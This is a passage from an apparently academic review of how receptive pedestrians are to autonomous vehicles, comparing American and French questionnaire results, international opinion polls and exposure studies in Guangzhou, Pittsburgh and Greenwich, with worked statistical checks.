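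Age was not significantly correlated with receptivity (r = 0.076, p = 0.068), though older people tended to be slightly more receptive. The makeup of the sample may explain this tendency. The men were about five years older than the women on average, so if men were more receptive, older respondents would look more receptive too, which could hide a decline with age. Deb also tested age differently, comparing three age groups on each subscale, while Gronier and colleagues correlated age with the total score.

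The link found in the American data between risky walking and confidence about crossing did not appear in the French data, where no part of the pedestrian behaviour questionnaire correlated significantly with any part of the PRQF.

The most obvious possible explanation is that the translated behaviour questionnaire was less reliable than the original. Alpha fell from 0.73 to 0.525 for errors and from 0.83 to 0.629 for aggression, both below the usual minimum of 0.70. Lower reliability weakens correlations, and this alone should reduce the French correlation for errors to about √(0.525 / 0.73), or 85%, of the American one. A correlation of 0.20 would shrink to 0.17, and a sample of 584 people is large enough to detect anything above about 0.08. Random noise is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation unless the American link was very weak. A more serious concern is that the error statements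 may no longer measure the same habit. For example, stepping out in the belief that cars will stop might be a mistake in one town but normal behaviour in another.

Gronier and colleagues also found that receptivity differed between people with and without a driving licence (p = 0.005), but not between people who had and had not been in a road accident. They did not ask respondents to imagine a particular crossing, so their data cannot show whether receptivity is correlated with willingness to cross, as it was in Deb's study.

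### Language, culture or just different people

The two samples differed in more than country, which may explain some of these differences. The American respondents were paid online workers, while the French speakers were unpaid volunteers reached through researchers' contacts. About 63% of the French speakers were women, compared with 43% of the Americans. If the American gap between men and women also held among the French speakers, the larger share of women alone would lower their average interaction score by about 0.11. The French speakers were also younger, at 32 on average against just under 36, and they answered some years later, when people had heard more about AVs.

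The sample also wasn't strictly a sample of France. The team did not analyse where respondents lived, and they suggest comparing French speakers in Quebec, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland. That would be a good design because the country would change while the wording stayed the same. Researchers could also do the reverse and randomly assign bilingual people in one country to the English or French version. Any difference beyond chance would then come from the wording, at least for bilingual people.

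In *Acceptance of fully autonomous vehicles by pedestrians in road crossing situations*, receptivity in a simulation varied with participants' nationality and place of residence. The study had only 39 participants, so each nationality can have had only a handful of people. The result is a reason to look at nationality, but it supports little beyond that.

### Questionnaires built in China and Germany

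A team could avoid translating the PRQF by using a questionnaire written for its own country. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2019) validated a Chinese scale on 1,453 people, about three times Deb's sample, in *Development and validation of a questionnaire to assess public receptivity*. However, their scale measures the public's acceptance of AVs, not willingness to cross.

Two of its four factors are about benefits (in general and in particular situations), and two are about concerns (with particular scenarios and with the system itself). The PRQF has no separate score for concerns, so someone who finds AVs both useful and alarming may get a middling score. Qu and colleagues found that people who didn't drive were more concerned and saw AVs as less useful. Together with the French result on licences, this suggests that a survey of pedestrians should record who drives, because a country with fewer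 drivers could look less receptive for that reason alone.

Nordhoff and colleagues wrote the AVAQ-P for pedestrians and tried it on 136 people in Germany, with an average age of 31.5. The answers did not follow the hierarchy of needs the team had started with, which ran from safety up to well-being. Instead, questions about comfort, relaxation and feeling safer merged into one large factor, which the team called performance expectancy. The other factors in the final version were social influence, expecting the AV to detect pedestrians, liking for technology, and intention to share the road with AVs.

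The structure needs to be tested on another sample before anyone relies on it. The analysis began with 44 questions and had only about three respondents per question, while Gronier and colleagues cite a minimum of five. The comparative fit index was 0.89 and the RMSEA was 0.10, which missed the team's own standards of at least 0.95 and at most 0.08.

Several AVAQ-P questions come from the PRQF but no longer measure the same thing. "I would feel safe to cross roads in front of FAVs" became a question about feeling *safer* than in front of human drivers. Germans averaged 3.56 on it, slightly below neutral, which can't be compared with the American 48%. They averaged 5.83 on expecting the AV to recognize them, but "expect" can mean either "predict" or "demand", and a pedestrian who distrusts AVs may demand recognition more strongly.

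Associations within the German sample are more useful. Men were more willing to share the road with AVs and older people were less willing, which matches the pattern in American responses to a related question.

*Development of a measurement instrument for pedestrians' initial trust in automated vehicles* presents another scale for pedestrians, based on 436 people and intended for tracking how trust changes. New scales like this may suit their own populations better, but a scale used in only one country cannot show how that country differs from America.

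### Has anyone tested it across countries?

No published study appears to have tested whether the PRQF is invariant between the United States and any other country. Gronier and colleagues tested item groupings only on French speakers and did not fit American and French answers together, so nobody knows whether the loadings match, let alone the intercepts.

The closest study is by Tolbert and Nojoumian, who surveyed 50 people in the United States, 66 in Germany and 41 in Panama. Four of their five scales passed all three steps. The exception was the scale of safe driving habits, where the loading of a question about signalling lane changes at night differed across the countries. Native speakers had checked the machine-translated questions, and the results give some support to translating questionnaires this way.

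These studies provide little evidence about pedestrians, though, because their scales cover how people drive, how they want a self-driving car to drive, and how far they trust it, mostly as passengers. The groups are also tiny. Invariance tests check for a worsening in fit, which is hard to detect reliably with 41 people, so a pass may only mean that the survey was too small to reveal a problem.

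Öztürk and colleagues used a suitably large sample, assessing all three kinds of invariance with about 1,000 drivers in each of nine countries, including the United States. They studied systems that monitor whether a driver is alert, but the same design would suit the PRQF. A large sample is not enough by itself. Saravanos pooled 18,603 drivers from 17 countries in one model and states that this was not a test of differences between countries. A pooled model assumes that the questions work the same way in every country.

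### Habits of answering

Even with a perfect translation, answers can differ because of response styles, which are people's habits in using a rating scale regardless of the question. Some people tend to agree with statements, some choose the ends of the scale, and some stay near the middle. Survey researchers have often found that these habits vary between countries, with more answers near the middle in East Asia, for example.

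A tendency to choose the middle of the scale shrinks differences in the answers. If one in five of the Americans who agreed that they would feel safe crossing had ticked "neutral" instead, the 48% would have been 38%, even though nobody felt any differently. This habit acts like a smaller loading, so the metric step might detect it.

A tendency to agree is harder to spot because it raises every intercept together. If people in one country add half a point to every rating, the safety score, which has no reversed statements, rises by the full 0.5. The interaction subscale rises by 0.375, because seven statements go up by 0.5 and the reversed one goes down by 0.5 after scoring. If half the statements were reversed, the average would not change.

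Gronier and colleagues recommend rewording the single reversed statement. Research on another questionnaire found that people misunderstand negative statements more often, and that such statements can form a separate group only because of their wording. Rewording is sensible for a survey within one country, but in a comparison between countries it removes the PRQF's only guard against habitual agreement. A better solution is to add statements that are positive in form but unfavourable to AVs, such as "I would wait until the AV had gone past."

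Another remedy is to have everyone rate the same short description, such as a car that brakes late but stops two metres from a pedestrian. If Americans rate the crossing 5 for safety and Koreans rate it 4, researchers can use the difference to adjust the other answers, provided that both groups picture the same scene. Some researchers instead subtract each person's average rating from all of their answers. This corrects for a habit of agreeing, but it also removes any real difference in overall receptivity, so researchers can't use it to compare levels between countries.

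Concrete answer options, such as "I would make sure it had stopped" in Deb's imagined crossing, leave less room for interpretation than "somewhat agree". Comparing statements within a country also helps. About 66% of Deb's respondents thought that AVs detect pedestrians correctly, and 48% would feel safe crossing. A habit of agreeing would raise both figures, so it would be unlikely to explain a similar gap between them in a second country.

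## Comparing national attitudes through international polls

Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries how they feel about self-driving cars, usually in a single question about riding in one. The answers measure trust or acceptance, so they can't replace a survey of pedestrians. Figures for different countries often aren't comparable, but where they are, they may show whether Americans are unusually wary.

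### From Thailand to France

Between 21 November and 5 December 2025, Ipsos asked 23,722 adults in 31 countries whether they would feel safe riding in a self-driving car (Ipsos, 2026). On average across the countries, 36% said they would and 36% said they would not. Ipsos gives each country's result as a net score, the percentage who would feel safe minus the percentage who would not.

| Country | Net score | Whom the sample represents |
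|---|---|---|
| Thailand (highest) | +58 | More urban, educated or affluent people |
| Malaysia | +53 | More urban, educated or affluent people |
| India | +47 | Much of the urban population |
| China | +39 | More urban, educated or affluent people |
| South Korea | +9 | Adults under 75 |
| Japan | −4 | Adults under 75 |
| Germany | −21 | Adults under 75 |
| United States | −25 | Adults under 75 |
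| Great Britain | −28 | Adults under 75 |
| France (lowest) | −37 | Adults under 75 |

A net score doesn't show how many people are undecided. America's −25 could mean that 25% would feel safe and 50% would not, or that 35% would and 60% would not. Ipsos reports that 53% of people in North America would not feel safe. If that region is just the United States and Canada, whose net scores average −29, about 24% would feel safe.

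Net scores also have a wider margin of error than single percentages, because they combine two of them. With the North American figures and 1,000 people, the margin is:

1.96 × √[(0.24 + 0.53 − 0.29²) / 1,000] = 0.051, or about 5 points

The margin of error for the difference between any two of the United States, Germany and Britain is about 7 points, so nobody can rank the three from these results. The 64-point gap between the United States and China is far too large to be due to chance.

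Sample composition is a bigger problem than chance. Ipsos considers its samples representative of adults under 75 in 17 of the countries. In the other 14, the respondents are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. The twelve highest net scores all come from those 14 countries. Among the 17 with representative samples, only South Korea has a positive score. Sorting the countries by sample quality therefore gives nearly the same picture as sorting them by enthusiasm.

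### A poll in which no country felt safe

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Majority of world's population feel self-driving cars are unsafe* reports results from the 2021 World Risk Poll, which covered 125,000 people in 121 countries. Worldwide, 27% would feel safe in a car without a human driver and 65% would not. No country had more people who would feel safe than unsafe, whereas Ipsos found 13 such countries.

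The conflict is clearest for Indonesia, which in 2021 had the lowest share of people who would feel safe, at 8.4%. Its net score in the Ipsos survey was +38, so at least 38% must have said they would feel safe.

The European figures are easier to reconcile. The motoring journalist Hubbard reported that 31% of Britons would have felt safe in 2021. A net score of −28 means that at most 36% gave that answer to Ipsos, so British opinion may hardly have changed. Sweden fell from near the top of one ranking to near the bottom of the other, mostly because Ipsos scores were high in Asia and Latin America. Its own figure may have fallen only from 40% to 34%.

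The questions differed in ways that matter. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe* reports that interviewers asked people to suppose that such cars arrive in the next few years, and then asked whether they would feel safe in one "or not". That wording makes the negative answer as easy to give as the positive one, and it mentions that the car has no driver. Ipsos instead asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a favourable statement, and included a neutral option.

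A habit of agreeing with survey questions may have raised some countries' Ipsos scores on self-driving cars. The twelve countries with the highest scores were all among the top thirteen in support for congestion charges, which was 65% in Thailand and 58% in China, against 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. People in those countries may really want both, but road pricing and robotaxis have little in common, and a general readiness to agree could also explain the overlap. The habit can't be uniform, because support for cycle lanes was slightly below average in India and Brazil.

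The polls were also taken four years apart, and opinion can change in that time, but it would be a mistake to read Indonesia's two figures as a fourfold rise in confidence.

### How much an educated panel inflates a national figure

An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. In a country where many people have little schooling or no internet access, the panel will miss most of them. The World Risk Poll included both groups, so its results give a rough idea of how much leaving them out skews a panel's results.

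Worldwide, 35% of people with post-secondary education would feel safe, compared with 28% of those with secondary education and 25% of those with primary education or less. Take an imaginary country where 15% of adults are in the top group, 45% in the middle and 40% at the bottom, and a panel there with shares of 60%, 35% and 5%:

whole country = 0.15 × 35 + 0.45 × 28 + 0.40 × 25 = about 28%

panel = 0.60 × 35 + 0.35 × 28 + 0.05 × 25 = about 32%

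The panel overstates the national figure by about four points, even though every respondent answers honestly. Weighting the answers by education would remove this error, but not the error from internet access. At each level of education, people with internet access were at least nine points more likely to feel safe than people without it. If half the country is offline, surveying only internet users adds roughly another five points to the overstatement.

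Gaps totalling nine points matter in a comparison between neighbours, but they are far too small to explain Indonesia, where the two polls differ by at least 30 points. These are worldwide gaps, though, and the Indonesian ones could be larger. Moving nine points of Chinese respondents from "safe" to "unsafe" would lower the net score from +39 to +21, still 46 points above the American score. People on Chinese online panels are probably keener to ride in these cars than Americans are, but this may not be true of people outside those panels, such as farmers in Gansu.

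### What careful national samples show

Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a third source, the International Social Survey Programme. Research institutions in 29 countries asked a total of about 42,000 adults the same questions, using sampling methods suited to each country. In the American version, recorded in the General Social Survey's *aidrive* entry, people rated "being driven in a driverless car" from 0 (totally uncomfortable) to 10 (totally comfortable).

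On average across the countries, 57% of respondents chose 3 or lower, which Bautista and colleagues count as uncomfortable. Americans were more uncomfortable than average, while people in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable. This agrees with Ipsos's results for the same countries, where its samples were representative, so it is fairly safe to say that Americans are warier of riding than Japanese or South Koreans are.

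The Philippines had the most discomfort of any country and, in the World Risk Poll, the largest share of people who would not feel safe, at 88%. Enthusiasm is therefore not shared across all of Asia, despite the regional averages. China, where a careful sample would help most, did not take part in the 29-country study. The fieldwork was also spread from late 2022 to early 2026, so some of the differences between countries may be differences between years.

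Bautista and colleagues also estimated that only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes lies between countries. The rest lies between people in the same country. That sounds as if nationality hardly matters, but in the kind of model they used, the share is:

share between countries = country variance / (country variance + 3.29)

where 3.29 is a fixed amount of variation between individuals. A share of 6% gives a country variance of 0.21, or a standard deviation of 0.46 in log odds. Around an average of 57% uncomfortable, a country one standard deviation more relaxed would have about 46%, and one that much warier about 68%. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to what any one person thinks, but a company launching a service would certainly notice the difference between 46% and 68%.

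### Americans and Britons, worked through

The easiest comparisons are between countries that share a language and a pollster. YouGov asked 1,002 American adults on 29 August 2025 how much they would trust a driverless taxi, and 22% said "a great deal" (4%) or "a fair amount" (18%). When YouGov asked 1,000 British adults on 14 October, 17% gave one of those two answers.

standard error of the gap = √(0.22 × 0.78 / 1,002 + 0.17 × 0.83 / 1,000) = 1.8 points

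95% interval = 5 ± 1.96 × 1.8 = about 1.5 to 8.5 points

Americans therefore seem slightly more trusting, but the difference could be trivial or fairly substantial. The interval assumes simple random sampling, but YouGov weighted both samples to match the population, which usually makes estimates less precise. If weighting had the same effect as halving the samples, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 9.9 points. Each total is also the sum of two rounded percentages, so the gap before rounding could have been anywhere from 3 to 7 points.

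The polls were just over six weeks apart, long enough for a crash or a launch to affect one and not the other. YouGov also weighted by race and political affiliation in America and by social grade in Britain. These are sensible choices in each country, but they mean the two samples were adjusted differently.

The two countries differ in the share of people who would be comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather, which is 29% of Americans and 22% of Britons. The shares who would be comfortable whatever the conditions are almost the same, at 11% of Americans and 12% of Britons.

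By November 2026, YouGov had compared eight countries. Its *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* describes Britons as the most wary, with 73% uneasy. AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In And The Brits Lead The World* (2026) lists the other countries as France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the United States, and calls Singapore an outlier, with 43% positive. Ipsos also found Singapore well ahead of the other seven, but found the French warier than the British. The order among wary Western countries changes from poll to poll, so it isn't a reliable basis for design decisions.

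News reports can also be unclear about which question people answered. AutoSpies reports that the 73% were uncomfortable with driverless cars being allowed on British roads, while *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) describes discomfort about riding in one. Only the first would be relevant to pedestrians, so the original question is worth finding.

### Londoners on their own streets

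Receptivity includes accepting AVs on local streets, which a recent London poll measured. For *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), commissioned by the Greater London Authority, YouGov asked 1,053 Londoners between 12 and 19 June whether they supported the use of driverless taxis in the city. Of those polled, 29% supported it, 42% opposed it, and 29% said they would be likely to use one.

When Londoners were asked to choose up to three concerns, 48% picked the vehicle's ability to respond to unexpected situations and 41% picked road danger. Only 25% picked job losses, although Jervis reports that Britons fear job losses most. Londoners may differ from other Britons, or the two questions may have offered different choices.

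Men, inner Londoners and people aged 35 to 49 were more likely than others to support the taxis, and women were more likely than men to pick road danger as a concern. The gender difference matches the American PRQF results, but the age difference doesn't quite match, since Deb found that people aged 30 or under were the most receptive.

These opinions predate the first licences, which London's transport authority granted in August 2026, according to AutoSpies. Later that year, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were still uncomfortable with the cars, though they tended to believe the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Deb's American respondents had shown a similar split between trust and comfort.

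### Whether the old rankings lasted

Writers on autonomous vehicles still quote national rankings from the 2010s. In *Public Opinion about Self-Driving Vehicles*, Schoettle and Sivak (2014) surveyed between 501 and 610 people in each of six countries. The table shows their results alongside the net scores from Ipsos.

| Country | Positive opinion, 2014 (%) | Negative opinion, 2014 (%) | Very concerned about riding, 2014 (%) | Net score for feeling safe, 2025 |
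|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87.2 | 3.0 | 12.3 | +39 |
| India | 84.2 | 3.2 | 40.4 | +47 |
| Australia | 61.9 | 11.3 | 27.9 | −20 |
| United States | 56.3 | 16.4 | 35.9 | −25 |
| Britain | 52.2 | 13.7 | 26.0 | −28 |
| Japan | 42.9 | 6.9 | 19.8 | −4 |

China and India still rank highest, and Australia, America and Britain are in the same order as before, though only a few points separate them. Japan has moved from last place to third, but its last place was doubtful because half of the Japanese respondents chose "neutral". Subtracting negative opinions from positive ones gives Japan a score of +36 in 2014, close to Britain's +39 and America's +40.

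The ranking of countries in the survey also depends heavily on the question. Indians had the second most positive opinion of self-driving cars but were by far the most concerned about riding in one. Chinese respondents were the least concerned about riding, yet 68% were very concerned about the safety consequences of a system failure, the highest share among the six countries.

Sampling could explain why China and India have kept ranking highest. In 2014, about 71% of the Chinese respondents and 93% of the Indian respondents had a degree, compared with 44% of the Americans. The Indian respondents also answered in English. Schoettle and Sivak acknowledged that the Chinese and Indian samples were less representative than the others. A later online survey that reaches similar people and gets the same result confirms that group's attitude but adds little evidence about the country as a whole.

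Other polls from the period rank the same countries highest. *These are the countries that trust self-driving cars the most* (World Economic Forum, 2020) reports a Deloitte study of six countries in which trust was highest in China. In an Ipsos poll (2019), Britain was already among the most negative countries, while nearly 80% of Indians looked forward to easier, more comfortable and more enjoyable travel. Kyriakidis et al. (2015) and Nordhoff et al. (2018) each surveyed several thousand people in more than a hundred countries, but well under a hundred per country on average, which is too few to rank countries reliably.

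### Culture and its rivals

People often explain these differences by national culture. They usually take national scores for values, such as those of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, and check whether the scores correlate with the poll results. His uncertainty avoidance index, which measures how uncomfortable a society is with ambiguity, seems the natural candidate, since a driverless car is new and uncertain.

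Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index is a poor predictor of national attitudes. France scores 86 on the index and Türkiye 85, but their Ipsos net scores are −37 and +40. Sweden scores 29 and China 30, but their net scores are −32 and +39. Individualism fits better, because the wary countries are mostly Western and individualist. They are also mostly rich, with safe roads and representative samples, so a correlation with individualism could come from any of these. With 31 countries and half a dozen cultural dimensions to test, at least one dimension is likely to fit by chance.

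A fairer test compares places with much culture in common. In an older survey for the law firm Kennedys, reported by London Loves Business, 55% of respondents in mainland China were comfortable with driverless taxis, compared with 15% in Hong Kong, 23% in Britain and 25% in the United States. Hong Kong differs from the mainland in income, government and much else, so the survey doesn't show what caused the gap, but it counts heavily against a shared Chinese culture as the reason for mainland enthusiasm.

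Income and road danger are better-supported explanations for national differences. Moody, Bailey and Zhao (2020) analysed answers from 33,958 people in 51 countries in *Public perceptions of autonomous vehicle safety*, controlling for individual differences such as age and education. People in developed countries with many cars and few road deaths tended to know more about AVs but were more pessimistic about their safety. People in developing countries with dangerous roads expected AVs to be safe enough for them sooner.

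In the World Risk Poll, people who were very worried about road crashes were less likely to say they would feel safe in a driverless car (24%) than people who weren't worried (30%). A pattern across countries need not hold among individuals, so the optimism in countries with dangerous roads must come from something other than personal fear of crashes.

The income pattern also depends on who answered. Ipsos found more confidence in many poorer countries. In the World Risk Poll, rich Denmark had the highest figure and Indonesia, Zambia and Gabon had the lowest, though Afghanistan, at 44%, was nearly level with Denmark. An online panel in a poor country consists largely of better-off people, which could produce the Ipsos pattern even if the country as a whole is wary.

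Government promotion is a plausible explanation for China's positive attitudes, but it is hard to test. Official permission alone isn't enough to make people feel safe, because Ipsos found that people in the United States, Britain and France mostly felt unsafe even though their countries allow or are testing AVs. Chinese respondents were also very positive in 2014, years before the technology company Baidu tested driverless taxis in Beijing, so promotion of those taxis can't explain that result, though a longer campaign for new technology in general might. Sample make-up is the only explanation here whose effect can be roughly calculated from the polls themselves, so it makes sense to correct for that before considering culture.

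### Riding is not crossing

Some patterns within countries are more consistent than the national averages. Moody and colleagues found that young men across the 51 countries they studied thought AVs were safer than other respondents did. In Afghanistan, 54% of men and 34% of women would feel safe riding in one. Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that this reflects restrictions on Afghan women driving alone, so a familiar gender gap can have a local cause. Still, an American finding that attitudes differ by gender is more likely to apply abroad than an American percentage.

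None of these results show whether people would cross in front of an AV. A few pollsters have come closer by asking about being near AVs. Pheby (2021) reported in *Are Brits comfortable with self-driving cars?* that 73% of Britons would be uncomfortable as passengers, and that most would be uncomfortable just being around a self-driving car. In an American survey by the Pew Research Center, 21% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing the road with AVs (27% of men and 15% of women). Respondents could have taken "sharing the road" to mean driving next to an AV as easily as walking in front of one. *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles* covers both riding in AVs and driving alongside them in 11 European countries, but all 11,827 respondents were drivers.

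Polls about riding in autonomous vehicles can rank countries on pedestrian receptivity only if the difference between people's willingness to ride in these vehicles and their willingness to cross in front of them is about the same everywhere. There is little reason to expect that, because willingness to cross also depends on habits learned from local drivers, who yield more readily in some countries than in others. China's high scores are therefore no evidence that Chinese pedestrians would cross more readily than Americans, and only studies of pedestrians in China can show whether they would.

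## Allowing for differences in knowledge and experience

Wang and colleagues expected receptivity to grow with experience, but they had no experienced pedestrians to study. Researchers in Guangzhou, Pittsburgh and London have since questioned people who had encountered AVs on the street, most of whom were fairly relaxed about the cars. Whether the encounters made them relaxed is less clear. This matters when applying an average from a place with few AVs to a city with many.

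### Hearing, understanding, riding and meeting

A person can have heard of AVs without understanding what they can do, or ride in one every week without ever crossing in front of one. A survey with questions only about "familiarity" can't distinguish between these kinds of knowledge and experience.

The best national figure is for riding. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 5% of American adults had done so by February 2026, and 93% had not. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,119 people, so the riders number only about 250. Of these, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 5% of people who had never tried it. Riders are still too rare to affect the national figure much:

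0.05 × 40 + 0.93 × 5 = about 7% of all adults

The best figures on meeting an AV on foot come from one city, Pittsburgh, where Uber began testing in September 2016. The local cycling and walking group Bike Pittsburgh (BikePGH) surveyed residents a few months later and again two years after that. According to BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019), the share of respondents who had met an AV while walking rose from 46% to 61%. The share who followed news about AVs to a moderate or large extent rose from 59% to 73%. In the second survey, 21% called themselves extremely familiar with the technology, 32% mostly familiar and 9% not familiar at all. Respondents chose to answer a survey about AVs, so experience, interest and familiarity were probably lower in Pittsburgh as a whole.

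Comparable figures on how many people in other countries have encountered an AV are hard to find, because international pollsters have mostly asked how people feel about AVs. The next best evidence is where AVs are operating.

In the United States, Waymo carries the public with nobody at the wheel. In September 2026 it opened in Las Vegas, its fourth new city that month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). Commercial robotaxis also run in several Chinese cities, including Guangzhou. In Britain, Uber and the technology company Wayve launched London's first service in September, but the Associated Press's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver with his hands ready to take over. Waymo had also planned to start there that month but had no permit as of 15 September. In Germany, Waymo was about to map streets and run tests with specialist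 drivers, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Services open and close quickly, so readers may want to check the operators' pages for the city in question.

A Londoner who has crossed in front of one of the Uber cars might truthfully say that she has encountered a self-driving taxi, even though there was a person in the front seat and she may have looked at him before stepping out. Most of the research on exposure has the same problem, because the test cars in Pittsburgh, the shuttles in Greenwich and the main car in the Guangzhou experiment all had staff on board.

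### Twenty minutes at a junction in Guangzhou

In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) took 33 people to a roughly 15-metre zebra crossing without traffic lights, in an area where commercial robotaxis operate. The robotaxi company Pony AI supplied an extra car, which drove through the junction repeatedly. A safety driver sat in front but never intervened, and a light on the roof showed that the car was driving itself. Participants wore sensors and had 20 minutes to cross as many times as they safely could. Each received 120 yuan (about $16.50).

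Before the day of the experiment, participants answered questions about their interest in new technology and their habits as pedestrians. They rated their trust in AVs just before the crossings and again afterwards. They completed the PRQF only afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether receptivity changed.

Chang and colleagues report that trust rose, but they do not give the average before or after. Their statistical model gives some idea of the size. Before the crossings, each extra point on the PRQF's interaction subscale went with 0.69 points more trust. Afterwards it went with 0.82 points more. Together with the model's estimate for time (−0.56), this implies:

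change in trust = −0.56 + (0.82 − 0.69) × interaction score

Someone with the highest interaction score, 7, would gain about 0.35 points on the six-point trust scale. Someone with a score of 5 would gain about 0.09, and someone below 4.3 would lose trust. The −0.56 has a standard error of 0.43, so these figures are rough. The published table gives −0.31 instead of 0.13 for the difference between the two slopes, but this is probably a misprint because it fits neither the slopes nor the table's test statistic. If the calculation is roughly right, the rise in trust was small for most people and may not have happened for the least receptive.

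Chang and colleagues think that good experiences strengthened the views people already had. That is possible, but they measured the interaction score after the crossings. A participant who enjoyed her 20 minutes would probably rate both trust and receptivity higher, which could produce the same pattern.

The results on walking habits are also weaker than they first appear. People who reported more errors as pedestrians trusted AVs more, as did people who were less considerate towards drivers. Chang and colleagues suggest that these people came to trust the car because it tolerated their mistakes. If so, their trust should have risen more than other people's during the experiment, but the final model contains no such effect. They trusted AVs more both before and after. The link between errors and trust does resemble Deb's American finding that error-prone pedestrians are more confident about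 crossing, but the French survey did not reproduce that finding.

A drone filmed every crossing from 50 metres up, but the paper includes no analysis of the recordings, so it does not show whether participants began to step out earlier, accept smaller gaps or stop looking at the car.

The study also had no control group. After 20 minutes of crossing one road, most people would feel more at ease there, whatever was driving past. Some may also have wanted to please the researchers who had introduced the car and were paying them. A control group could have spent the same 20 minutes crossing among human-driven cars and answered the same questions. To use invented numbers, if trust rose from 4.0 to 4.5 in the robotaxi group and from 4.0 to 4.3 in the control group, the robotaxis would account for 0.2 of the 0.5-point rise.

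Without that comparison, the experiment shows only that brief exposure to well-behaved robotaxis did not make this group less receptive to them. The group was unusually young, with 31 of the 33 participants under 35. All of them lived near the site, so many had probably encountered robotaxis before, and their "before" ratings may not reflect the views of people new to the vehicles.

### Pittsburgh before and after a death

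The Pittsburgh data cover more people and a longer period, but with less control over who answered. BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017) reports 321 responses from the group's donor-members and 798 from the public. Among the public, 20% of those who had never cycled near an AV disapproved of using the city as a test site, compared with 16% of those who had. BikePGH concluded that experience makes people more accepting. But with this many respondents, the margin of error on the difference is between five and six points, so the four-point gap could easily be due to chance. About 10% of members disapproved, whether or not they had encountered the cars.

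Penmetsa, Adanu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles*, analysed BikePGH's data and found a clearer difference on another question. Pedestrians and cyclists who had encountered AVs expected significantly greater safety benefits from them than those who had not. The team recommended giving the public more chances to encounter the cars. This recommendation depends on the encounters having caused the optimism, but people who already like AVs may be more likely to notice one, remember it and fill in a survey about it.

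Comparing the two surveys avoids part of this problem, because Pittsburghers met more AVs over the two years whether they wanted to or not. Respondents felt slightly safer around AVs in 2019 than in 2017, and in both years felt safer around AVs than around human drivers. About 70% approved of the testing, with no significant change between the surveys. Even if experience does reduce disapproval by four points, a 15-point rise in the share of people with experience would lower total disapproval by only 0.6 points (0.15 × 4), which is too little for a survey of this size to detect. The mix of respondents also changed, as members made up nearly half of the 2019 sample, but only about 29% of the 2017 responses came through the members' email. Members were already more favorable to the testing.

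People's comments reveal more about what they had learned. In 2017, some found the cars so cautious that they were hard to predict, and several pedestrians complained that AVs had not stopped for them at crosswalks. By 2019, the usual description was "unremarkable". Some cyclists said they took extra care near an AV, while others admitted to testing how it would react. Both groups would count as exposed to AVs, although they had learned opposite lessons.

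The fatal crash in Tempe happened between the two surveys. In 2019, 37% of respondents said it had made them more negative about sharing the road with AVs, about 60% said it had made no difference, and nearly 3% had become more positive. Many of the comments blamed Uber and its handling of the death rather than the technology. That may be why so many people reported a worse opinion while approval of the testing held steady. It also means a crash could do more damage to opinion of AVs in a country where people know only one operator, because they would have no other company to compare it with.

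News of a crash also reaches countries without any AVs, where people can hear about it without having had the uneventful encounters that might offset it. The Guangzhou experiment provides no evidence on this effect because the cars always behaved safely, and Chang and colleagues call for research on failures and near-crashes.

### Who turned up in Greenwich

In early 2018, small driverless shuttles ran for about a month along a riverside path in Greenwich, London, at up to 15 km/h. Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018) compared two surveys in *Perceptions of, and behaviours around, driverless vehicles*. Before the trial, 43% of 916 members of the British public were positive about AVs on public roads, at least under certain conditions. Among 65 people who had encountered the shuttles, the figure was 84%.

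Support was about twice as high in the shuttle survey, but most of the 41-point difference between the surveys probably reflects who chose to take part. The respondents were different people, and 57 of the 65 in the shuttle survey had taken a ride. When Hulse and colleagues asked them directly how the encounter had affected their opinion, 55% said they had already been positive. About 17% had become more positive and 11% less so, a net gain of about six points. That gain can't be compared directly with the 41-point difference because the questions were not identical.

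Only seven of the 65 respondents had met the shuttles on foot. They rated the risk at 2.71 on average on a seven-point scale, while passengers rated it at 1.65. Seven people are barely evidence, but a pleasant ride may not reassure anyone about crossing the road.

People's concerns also changed. Before the trial, those who gave conditional support mostly wanted thorough safety testing. Those who had encountered the shuttles were more concerned that the vehicles would take over space for walking and cycling. Exposure could therefore affect receptivity in two ways, making people more confident that an AV will stop but less willing to have it on their street.

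Hulse and colleagues also watched 66 people cross as a shuttle approached: 48% crossed in front of it, 41% went behind it and 11% waited for it to pass. People were less likely to cross in front when the shuttle was within 10 metres, which suggests that they judged the gap much as they would with any vehicle. Nobody tried to communicate with the shuttle or the people in it. The path had no ordinary cars for comparison, and a shuttle moving at the speed of a bicycle is not very frightening, so the 48% should not be applied to a city street.

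### Information and digital skills

Where people cannot encounter AVs, information is the obvious substitute for experience. Schwartz and Gronier held their focus groups with 14 French speakers, nine of them French, from an institute in Luxembourg. Participants imagined AVs arriving in their town the following year. They felt poorly informed and asked for test results, accident statistics, free rides and an explanation of what the car would do if it could not brake in time. One participant expected external signals to become unnecessary after five or six years, once people had learned to trust the car.

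The participants' total PRQF scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.94 and averaged about 3.1, well below neutral. There were only 14 participants, all volunteers, so the average can't be generalized to France. The sessions took place in April 2021, more than four years before the paper appeared, so they are out of date as a measure of what French speakers know now. Participants asked for information, but nobody tested whether it would make them more willing to cross. An honest answer about what happens when the car can't brake might make them less willing.

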